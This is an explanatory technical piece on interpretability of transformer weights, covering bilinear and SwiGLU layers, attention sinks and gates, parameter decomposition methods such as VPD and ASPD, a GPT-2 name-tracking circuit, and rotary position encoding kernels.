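### What SiLU takes away

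The layers in most current models still contain the SiLU function. Since SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, a SwiGLU neuron with gate row g and up row v computes

SiLU(g^T x)(v^T x) = σ(g^T x) × (g^T x)(v^T x).

A SwiGLU neuron's output is a bilinear neuron's output multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. When the gate reading is 4 and the other reading is 3, the bilinear neuron gives 12 and the SwiGLU neuron gives 11.8. When the readings are −4 and −3, the bilinear neuron still gives 12, but the SwiGLU neuron gives only 0.2.

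For one input, a researcher can hold the sigmoid factors fixed and get an exact Q_u, but these factors change with the input, so no single matrix describes the layer on every input. A table of pairwise interactions is also incomplete. For small z, SiLU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4, so the neuron's activation includes the term (g^T x)²(v^T x)/4, a product of three readings. The nonlinearity also lets separate pieces of a layer's weights affect one another.

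One workaround is to remove the nonlinearity from a trained model. The function z σ(βz) equals SiLU when β is 1 and z/2 when β is 0, so lowering β from 1 to 0 turns SwiGLU into a bilinear layer gradually. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training and continued for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with β left at 1, which means the typical probability of the correct next token was about 5% lower. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and they tried only one schedule. But the result is a new model, and a similar loss doesn't guarantee that it works the same way as the original.

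The alternative is to leave the model alone and approximate its layers. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the linear or quadratic function closest to a given layer, on the assumption that its inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution or a mixture of several. For a ReLU neuron whose reading z is standard normal, the best quadratic is

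ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50 z + 0.20 z².

A quadratic approximation accounts for about 97% of a ReLU neuron's variance, but it fails far from typical inputs. At z = −6 it gives 4.4, whereas ReLU gives 0. Gated neurons are harder to approximate. For a SwiGLU neuron with two independent standard normal readings, a quadratic accounts for about 82% of the variance, because it can't include products of three readings, such as one reading squared times the other.

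The derivation covers gated layers, but Belrose and Rigg's experiments used a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in its output. To test whether the approximations captured what the network relied on, they removed from every image the ten directions, out of 784, that the linear approximation uses. Removing four lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten lowered it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

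The method suits MNIST unusually well because a mixture of Gaussians produces images that people find hard to tell from real ones. It is probably a worse fit for the residual stream of a language model, where a sparse feature is absent from most tokens and strong on a few. A Gaussian approximation is likely to be worst on those few. Belrose and Rigg also think that nothing beyond a quadratic is feasible to compute for large layers. Even for MNIST's 784 pixels, the exact calculation with a mixture of Gaussians was too big, so they started from a simpler solution and refined it by training on samples.

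### Deeper models and attention without softmax

Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so three layers can multiply up to eight inputs together. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained such stacks to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. Their algorithm finds the important directions at each layer by their effect on the whole network. In a three-layer model, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

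An SVD of each layer separately would have missed most of this structure. By one measure, it gave about 83, 166, 101 and 229 effective dimensions at the four points between the model's parts, while the new algorithm gave about 2, 3, 13 and 6. The first two layers were almost linear, with about 90% of their weight on products of an input and a constant. At every depth, the model's accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below a ReLU network's (85.4% against 87.3% with three layers), although the paper's abstract describes it as equal to that of ordinary networks.

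To describe a whole transformer in this way, researchers also have to replace softmax. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores instead:

A_qk = (x_q^T M_1 x_k)(x_q^T M_2 x_k),

where M_1 and M_2 are two QK forms. A head's output is then a polynomial of degree five, with two factors from the current token, two from the token it attends to and one more from the value it copies. Tokens no longer compete for shares, so a pair's score directly determines how much the head copies.

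Riggs (2026), in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. A model that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss and had 10% more parameters. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. Smaller versions did much worse, perhaps because other researchers had tuned the training code for softmax models of that size.

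*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses such architectures to compare models from their weights alone. Its measure, tensor similarity, extends cosine similarity to the tensor that describes a whole model. It equals 1 if and only if two models compute the same function up to a positive factor, even if their weights are arranged differently. An algorithm computes it layer by layer without building the full tensor.

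One test used a digit classifier trained to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. The altered model behaved normally on clean images, so comparisons of outputs missed the change. Tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. But the measure requires a version of the model from before the change, and a drop in similarity doesn't show that the diamond is the trigger. It also weights differences by how much they would matter on Gaussian inputs, so a difference that matters only on unusual text might barely change the score.

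Other recent work applies tensors to ordinary models. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire softmax transformer as one fourth-order tensor, but the tensor depends on the input, so it describes the model's behaviour on one text at a time. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic features to describe activations that vary in several dimensions at once. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider field, found only three substantive works on interpretability.

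### Attention as a gate

Attention heads can also act as gates. A head with nothing useful to copy can avoid writing anything by attending to an attention sink whose output W_OV x is close to zero. The sink is often the first token in the text. If it is token 0, then

h_q ≈ (1 − A_q0) × (what the head would write without token 0),

and the softmax formula gives

1 − A_q0 = σ(log Σ_{j≠0} exp(s_qj) − s_q0).

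The head therefore has a sigmoid gate, which opens when the other tokens' scores outweigh the sink's. If the sink scores 6 and three other tokens score 0, 1 and 2, the gate is 0.03. Adding a token with a score of 8 raises it to 0.88.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that training can produce this arrangement. They trained one head to output zero for tokens with a positive component along a fixed direction (about half of them) and to copy the rest. The head learned to send attention from the first group to a sink with a value near zero, and one large singular value dominated the head's QK form.

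Telling whether a sink switches a head off requires examining the head's OV side as well as its attention pattern. Fesser and colleagues also found sinks with values of normal size, which cause a head to add nearly the same vector at every position. In DINOv2, a vision transformer with both kinds of sink, setting a sink's near-zero value to exactly zero barely changed the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value changed them considerably. Setting a sink's normal-sized value to zero had a large effect.

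*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that more than 12% of attention heads are inactive on average, judging by whether removing them affects accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The size of a head's output identified inactive heads better than its attention pattern did.

Some newer designs give each head an explicit gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants. In the best one, the gate multiplies the head's combined values before W_O writes them:

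h_q = W_O (g_q ⊙ Σ_k A_qk W_V x_k), where g_q = σ(W_g x_q).

They tested several forms of this gate in models with 15 billion parameters. Lower perplexity is better.

| Gate on the head's output | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One value per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
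| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can close completely. One would expect this if heads had been using the sink as a gate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found the same pattern and also suggests that sinks serve as a "learned gate". Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in perplexity to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between W_V and W_O, since even a gate that ignored the input helped somewhat.

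An explicit gate doesn't remove every sink. When Fesser and colleagues added one to a vision transformer, near-zero sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks that write the same vector everywhere rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A researcher looking for switched-off heads in a gated model should therefore look at the gate values rather than the attention pattern.

The gate also changes what the weights can explain. Moving it inside the sum gives

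h_q = Σ_k A_qk (W_O diag(g_q) W_V) x_k,

where diag(g_q) is the diagonal matrix with the gate's values. The OV map is no longer one fixed matrix, because what a head copies now depends on the token it copies to. As *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out, a gate with one value per entry shrinks some entries more than others and does so differently on each token. It also gives the individual entries of a value a meaning that they lack in an ordinary head, where any invertible matrix M can mix them without changing W_OV. A gate with one value per head only rescales W_OV, so the eigenvalue test for copying still works, and in Qiu and colleagues' comparison this simpler gate raised perplexity by only 0.03.

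## Can weights be split into parts that each do one job?

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but they don't necessarily do one job each. Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku involved many heads, and the head that helps measure line width also joins the pieces of long words. To find better units, parameter decomposition writes a trained network's weights as a sum of small parts and tries to choose them so that only a few matter on any one token.

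For a single weight matrix W, the sum is

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_c^T, so that W x ≈ Σ_c (v_c^T x) u_c.

Each term is a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one piece of the matrix. It reads one direction, v_c, from the input and writes one direction, u_c, to the output. If the input has no component along v_c, the subcomponent writes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output.

An SVD has the same form, but it can't have more terms than the rank of the matrix, and its directions must be orthogonal. A network that stores features in superposition may need more terms. Suppose W squeezes three features into two dimensions and writes them 120 degrees apart:

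feature 1 → (1, 0), feature 2 → (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 → (−0.5, −0.87).

The matrix has rank two, so its SVD has two terms, and at least two of the three features need both. If the matrix is instead split into three subcomponents, one for each feature, each feature needs only its own subcomponent.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Most of these sums don't reflect how the network works, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

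### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three requirements for splitting a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one component, whose weights may lie in several layers. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

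Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty on the components' singular values pushes each component to have low rank and span few layers. The researchers tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One stored features in superposition, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors.

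The method needed too much compute and memory to work on much larger networks, because each component is as big as the whole network. Ten thousand components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The user also had to choose k in advance, and only a narrow range of settings gave the right answer.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the whole-network components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. For a matrix of 768 by 768, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a learned causal importance g_c, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the network needs subcomponent c on a given input. During training, each subcomponent gets a random mask m_c:

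m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, and W' = Σ_c m_c u_c v_c^T,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g_c is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the network with weights W' still has to give the original output. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if the network needs it.

Random masks make this a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so both could be labeled unimportant. Masks of 0.9 and 0.2 scale their contributions to 2.7 and −0.6, which changes the score by 2.1, so training has to mark them as important. The stochastic method recovered the mechanisms of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones that the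 attribution-based method could not handle.

In a language model, a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on other tokens. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", in which the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. They added a small attention network to the importance function and decomposed a two-layer toy transformer that had learned induction. Each query and key matrix needed one subcomponent, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, presumably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The decomposed model reproduced the original model's output almost exactly, but its first-layer attention pattern was noticeably different.

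Christensen and Smith also applied the method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. They found subcomponents in the first MLP layer that were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and another that was active only on "Woods". Suppressing these subcomponents' directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely. The edited model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport. With so little text, most subcomponents are inactive, and training can turn them into a circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, the researchers added losses computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time.

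### Five losses

The princess study by Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition and applied it to a full language model. They abbreviate it VPD, because the attribution-based method had already taken the initials APD. Random masks rarely hit on the few combinations that do the most damage, so VPD searches for them. It trains the subcomponents with five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
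|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most harmful masks a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | high causal importances |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that many tokens need |
| Leftover weights | the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents |

The two reconstruction losses measure how much masking changes the model's next-token probabilities. For the adversarial loss, an optimiser adjusts the numbers r_c to maximise this change, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to minimise it. The optimiser can't mask a subcomponent with an importance of 1. The stochastic loss keeps training from stalling early on and from fitting the worst masks at the expense of ordinary ones.

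The importance minimality loss raises each subcomponent's importance g to the power p, sums the results over all subcomponents, and averages over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the sum at first but 0.40 at the end, when the sum is closer to the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance.

A rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs, and the importance loss has no reason to separate them. The frequency minimality loss supplies one. For a subcomponent whose values of g^p add up to S over a batch of text, it is proportional to

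S log₂(1 + S).

A subcomponent that does one job on 500 tokens and another on 500 different tokens has a penalty of 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Two subcomponents that each do one of the jobs have a combined penalty of 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,970. The importance loss is the same in both cases, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the total loss.

The parts and the leftover, Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_c^T, add up exactly to the original weights. VPD treats the leftover as one more part with an importance of 0, so the masks can switch it on or off. The fifth loss keeps the entries of Δ small.

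The importances come from a separate transformer that takes as input the small model's activations at every token, including later ones. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the small model. Without it, a researcher wouldn't know which subcomponents the small model needs on a new text, even though it isn't part of the description of the weights.

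### Ten thousand parts in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the 24 matrices of their 67-million-weight model 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) had an importance above 0 at a given token. The second layer had 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 3,709 in the first and 3,472 in the last.

To check how much of the model these parts account for, the researchers left out the leftover weights and measured the prediction loss on new text with different masks. They also looked up when the original model had reached the same loss during its own training:

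| Masks | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents almost reproduce the model. When only the 205 that supposedly matter at each token are switched on, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 21% lower, and the model performs only as well as it did after 12% of its training. Masks chosen to harm performance give even worse results, and a longer search than the one used in training finds some that ruin the output.

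Most subcomponents appear to have a recognisable role. In the second attention layer, for example, one value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words for times and places. To test this more widely, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which the same subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features when importances below 0.1 were discarded, but much worse without that cutoff.

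Some subcomponents still seem to do more than one job. The subcomponent of the first MLP layer that writes a female signal at "princess" is also active in unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. Others seem to do one thing when their reading v_c^T x is positive and another when it is negative. A single job can also require several subcomponents in different matrices. VPD's clustering step groups such subcomponents only if they matter at the same token, so it could miss an induction mechanism, whose query and key parts act at different tokens.

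### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or the total number of weights in the active parts.

But the comparison favoured VPD, which was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output separately. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. VPD's performance still depended less on being tested in the same setting it was trained in. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful replacement should do about equally well in both settings,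 but the transcoders tended to do well only in the one they were trained in.

Extra capacity can split the features of a sparse dictionary. To test whether it also splits VPD's parts, the researchers trained VPD with capacities from about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use at every capacity, counting those active at least once in a million tokens (the figure of 9,972 uses a different cutoff). The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given.

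Masking leads to a penalty when a decomposition uses separate copies of the same operation for different contexts. Suppose a matrix turns one direction into an output of size 1, and a decomposition uses two copies of that operation, one for news and one for fiction. On a news text, the fiction copy has an importance of 0, so its mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The output then varies between 1 and 2 when it should be 1, and the reconstruction losses penalise the error. A transcoder can have separate features for news and fiction without this error, because a feature that isn't active stays off.

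The flat count shows that VPD doesn't subdivide its parts just because it has room for more. But a method could produce the same number of wrong parts each time, so the count doesn't show that VPD's parts are the right ones.

### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

VPD splits the query and key matrices separately, but together the pieces also split the QK form. The query matrix stacks six heads, so each write direction u_c has six blocks of 128 entries. If u_c^h is the block for head h, the head's score for two tokens at distance τ is

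Σ_c Σ_c' (v_c^T x_q) × ((u_c^h)^T R_τ u_c'^h) × (v_c'^T x_k),

apart from the leftover weights. Here c runs over the query subcomponents and c' over the key subcomponents. The first and last factors say how strongly each token matches a read direction. The middle factor comes from the weights and says what the pair does to the score in head h at that distance.

This has the same form as a QK attribution, but it uses pieces of the weights instead of dictionary features and has far fewer pairs. The second attention layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which gives 720 pairs per head. Because all heads share the same read directions, one pair can act in several heads at once. None of the query or key subcomponents in this layer is confined to a single head.

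The weights alone don't determine whether a pair raises or lowers attention, because reversing the signs of both u_c and v_c leaves the subcomponent unchanged but reverses the sign of its reading. To summarise a pair by one fixed strength, the researchers therefore also use data to check whether the reading is usually positive or negative on the tokens where the subcomponent matters.

Most of the attention in this layer goes to recent tokens or punctuation and involves a subcomponent that is active almost everywhere. Query subcomponent 308 is more selective. It responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists", but its causal importance on them is often 0. For example, it matters in "it's hard" and "There is a theorem" but not in "the challenge is enormous".

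This is because a query can change attention only if some earlier token has a key that interacts with it, and query subcomponent 308 interacts strongly with just two key subcomponents. Subcomponent 218 responds to "it", while 485 responds most to "there" and less to "here" and "it".

| Text | Query 308 at the verb | Key 218 | Key 485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it is" | strong | strong | weaker |
| "there is" | strong | none | strong |
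| "he is" | strong | none | none |

The query subcomponent responds similarly to all three verbs, and only the pairing with an earlier word separates them. The pairing could help the model predict what follows, since "there is" usually introduces something new. Mostly the same value subcomponents tend to matter alongside both keys, so the two pairs carry similar information forward.

The rule is cruder than the grammatical distinction it resembles. The pair of 308 and 218 responds both to "it is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing, and to "it is mine", where "it" refers to an object. The pair also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

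Both interactions are strongest in one head (L1H3), weaker in a second (L1H5) and close to zero in the other four. An analysis of L1H3 alone would have found most of the rule but missed the part in L1H5. The evidence for the detector, which comes from the weights, example texts and learned importances, is weaker than the evidence for the attention to recent tokens, which the researchers also tested by removing the query subcomponent responsible.

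### Rewriting an emoticon

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. The third MLP layer's W_down has six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to a colon elsewhere. They changed what one of these subcomponents writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

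The new matrix is

W' = W − (u_c + α û_o) v_c^T,

where û_o is the unit vector that raises the score of the token "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes the old subcomponent and adds one that reads the same direction but writes −α û_o. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading is negative at emoticons, so the two signs cancel and the score of "o" goes up.

The edit worked as intended. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, a standard way of modifying a model by adding a small trained matrix to its weights. The adapters learned to predict "o" at the same places while changing other predictions as little as possible.

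| Adapter's training set | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | smaller than the manual edit's | larger |
| 947 examples | smaller | smaller |

With enough data, ordinary training beat the manual edit. The edit needed no training and had a predictable purpose, but the researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them. The adapters also depended on the decomposition, because their training examples came from tokens where the chosen subcomponent was important, and without it the emoticons would have had to be found another way.

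### Tying the parts to features

VPD learns from the model's final output, which gets harder in deeper models because a matrix's effect passes through more layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns from the matrix's own output instead. ASPD also uses a sparse dictionary to narrow down the infinitely many ways to split a matrix.

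ASPD gives the dictionary as many features as the matrix has subcomponents and pairs them one to one. An encoder reads the residual stream vector r and gives each feature a strength f_c(r), which is zero for most features. Subcomponent c is on when feature c is active and off otherwise:

ŷ = Σ_c [f_c(r) > 0] (v_c^T x) u_c,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Training minimises

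‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²,

where y = W x is the matrix's true output and r̂ is the vector that the dictionary rebuilds from the feature strengths. The first term makes the active subcomponents do the matrix's work. The second makes the signals that switch them on into a usable dictionary, so whatever label fits feature c also says when subcomponent c is active.

A transcoder is a special case in which one direction determines both whether a part is active and what it reads. ASPD separates the two, so a subcomponent could, for example, be active only in texts about news organisations but read something else.

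Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with a transcoder and with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. The table shows the results for W_down in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and for the attention output matrix in a middle layer of Qwen-3-8B.

| Model and method | Odd one out (chance 0.20) | Overlap | Match (chance 0) | Edit against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
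| Gemma, transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| Gemma, VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, ASPD | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 6.7 |
| Qwen, transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.9 |

The first score comes from the same odd-one-out test as before. Overlap measures how much different subcomponents respond to the same tokens, so lower is better. The match score is needed because ASPD's triggers are readable by design, but a subcomponent with a readable trigger could still write something unrelated. To compute this score, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, and a language model judged whether each subcomponent resembled the feature it affected most.

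For the last column, they picked a target feature of that autoencoder, deleted the subcomponents that affected it most and measured what share of the total change in features fell on the target. The column shows this share divided by the share from deleting random subcomponents. The shares themselves are small. In Qwen, 5.3% of the change fell on the target with ASPD and 5.0% with the transcoder, so the two were almost equally precise. ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because a smaller share of the change fell on the target when its subcomponents were deleted at random.

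The scores show a clear gap between VPD and the other two methods on these larger models, but no general advantage for ASPD over the transcoder. Pairing subcomponents with features made them much easier to interpret in Gemma but not in Qwen.

VPD might do better with longer training and tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, whereas the original VPD run used about 13 billion. They also used the same importance penalty for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it usually needs tuning for each new model. They did try two adjustments, ignoring low importances and automatically controlling the number of active subcomponents, but VPD stayed near chance on both large models.

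### A circuit for tracking names

To see whether the parts fit together, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents. They then studied a version of the Mary and John task, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They could compare their results with the circuit of heads that researchers had mapped for this task in 2022.

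The subcomponents explain each step. At "went", a head attends to "John" and writes a signal that the current token follows a name. At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went" because a query subcomponent for names interacts with a key subcomponent for tokens that follow a name. Deleting that pair of subcomponents from the weights removed this attention. Another head attends from the second "John" to the first and writes a signal that the name is repeated.

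Both signals feed a later head at the final word, "to". The head's query subcomponent responds to prepositions, and its key subcomponent responds to names, more strongly when they are repeated. Deleting these two subcomponents greatly reduced the attention to the second "John". The head's output helps direct other heads' attention to "Mary".

One of those heads raises the scores of female names and lowers those of male names, and the researchers found no subcomponent specific to "Mary". A rule based on gender can't choose between two women, so the parts they describe don't explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "Susan". The induction step likewise has a part for tokens after any name but none for the token after "John". The researchers measured the deletions' effect on attention patterns rather than on the model's answer. Because they already knew which heads to examine, the circuit doesn't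 test whether ASPD could find an unknown explanation, but it is good evidence that the method can add detail to a known one.

### Must the parts survive ablation?

ASPD leaves out two of VPD's central requirements. Its subcomponents don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the model doesn't have to keep working when inactive subcomponents are partly switched on.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the second requirement with a counterexample. A decomposition could have one component for each training text that produces exactly the right output on that text and is marked as the only one needed there. One more component would make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would score perfectly on a test that switches off all unneeded components at once, even though it is only a lookup table and doesn't describe how the model works. It would fail once the masks switched on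 some of the other components.

Cao and colleagues object on practical grounds. When they added a random-mask loss to the transcoder, its odd-one-out score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 in Qwen. They then removed the ablation losses from a version of VPD that also learned from the matrix's output. The score rose slightly in Gemma and Qwen and fell in GPT-2, while edits became less precise in all three models. They could not add the adversarial loss to the transcoder without redesigning it, so they have not tested the full VPD requirement on the transcoder.

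These results measure how readable the parts are, but they don't address the counterexample, which is about whether the parts belong to the model. A lookup table with one component per topic might do very well on the odd-one-out test. Unlike a lookup table, ASPD must rebuild the output of a real matrix from limited pieces. But that requirement applies only to the active parts, and the method can still cover one operation with several narrow copies.

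The ablation loss is meant to prevent such splitting, but Cao and colleagues suspect that it occurred in their own circuit. The decomposition of GPT-2 contained many subcomponents for a token that follows a name, but only a few of them mattered. Either the model distinguishes cases that the researchers haven't recognised, or the method divided one mechanism into many.

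## How does the distance between tokens enter the score?

The score of a pair of subcomponents contains a matrix R_τ that changes with the distance τ between the two tokens. Without it, a head could compare only the tokens' contents, so a first-layer head would give copies of a word the same score and could not tell the nearest "very" from the first one in "very, very, very good". *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses such repetitions to prove that a head without position encoding cannot learn to attend to the previous token.

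### Turning queries and keys

The matrix R_τ comes from rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The model that completes "The princess lost" splits a head's 128 query entries into 64 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It does the same with the key. At position n it turns the i-th arrow by an angle nω_i. In a common setting the frequencies are

ω_i = 10,000^(−2i/128), for i = 0, 1, …, 63.

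The first arrow turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, so it completes a full turn in a little over six tokens. The last arrow takes about 54,000 tokens to complete one.

Moving both tokens ten places along turns both arrows by the same extra angle, which leaves their dot product unchanged. The score therefore depends on position only through the distance τ, the query's position minus the key's:

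s(τ) = x_q^T W_Q^T R_τ W_K x_k,

where R_τ turns the i-th arrow of the key backwards by ω_iτ. At τ = 0 nothing turns, and the matrix in the middle is the familiar W_QK.

Now hold the contents of the two tokens fixed. In pair i, let the query arrow have length |q_i| and angle α_i, and the key arrow length |k_i| and angle β_i. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and after turning that angle is α_i − β_i + ω_iτ. Adding up the pairs gives

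s(τ) = Σ_i a_i cos(ω_i τ + φ_i), where a_i = |q_i||k_i| and φ_i = α_i − β_i.

This function is the positional kernel. The amplitude a_i sets the size of a pair's contribution, and the phase φ_i sets the distances at which that contribution peaks. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) proves that in a head that rotates all its entries, fixed contents can produce these sums with any amplitudes and phases, but no other functions of distance. Such a head can only approximate, for example, a score that is high at distance 1 and perfectly flat beyond it. Some models, including Pythia and Phi-1, rotate only part of each query and key, and the remaining entries add a term that doesn't depend on distance.

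### Why a head needs several frequencies

Take a head with only two pairs, with frequencies 1 and 0.5 and amplitudes of 4. To make both peak at the previous token, set the phases to −1 and −0.5:

s(τ) = 4 cos(τ − 1) + 4 cos(0.5τ − 0.5).

| Distance τ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 3.8 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
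| 14 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |

With the first frequency alone, the token seven places back would score 3.8, almost as much as the previous token's 4.0. The second frequency cancels this second peak. But at distance 14, both arrows point nearly the same way as they did at distance 1, so the score rises again to 7.5. After softmax, that token would get 63% as much attention as the previous one. A third pair with frequency 0.1, amplitude 4 and phase −0.1 would add 4 to the score at distance 1 but only 1.1 at distance 14, reducing the 63% to about 3%.

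Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that slow pairs do this in Phi-1, a small language model with a context of 2,048 tokens. In one head that attends mainly to the nearest tokens, the largest pair turns less than half a circle over the whole context. Leaving this pair out of the kernel raises the scores of the nearest 50 tokens by about the same amount, so their softmax weights relative to one another barely change. Further away, the faster pairs realign at certain distances, and without the slow pair the head would attend there too. Phi-1's fastest pair also resembles the worked example. In the heads where it is largest, the query and key arrows differ by about 1 radian, the amount the pair turns in one token, so its contribution peaks at the previous token.

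Barbero and colleagues showed that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance only under special conditions, such as when all entries of the query and key are equal, though textbook accounts often use this fading to justify the encoding. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the head's attention peak at that distance.

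The phases are what put the peak at distance 1. Each term of the kernel splits into two parts:

a cos(ωτ + φ) = a cos φ cos ωτ − a sin φ sin ωτ.

The cosine part is the same for a token τ places back as for one τ places ahead, so only the sine part distinguishes them. In the worked example, dropping the sine parts leaves the score at distance 0 at 5.7 but lowers the score at distance 1 from 8.0 to 4.2, so the head would now give the current token the higher score.

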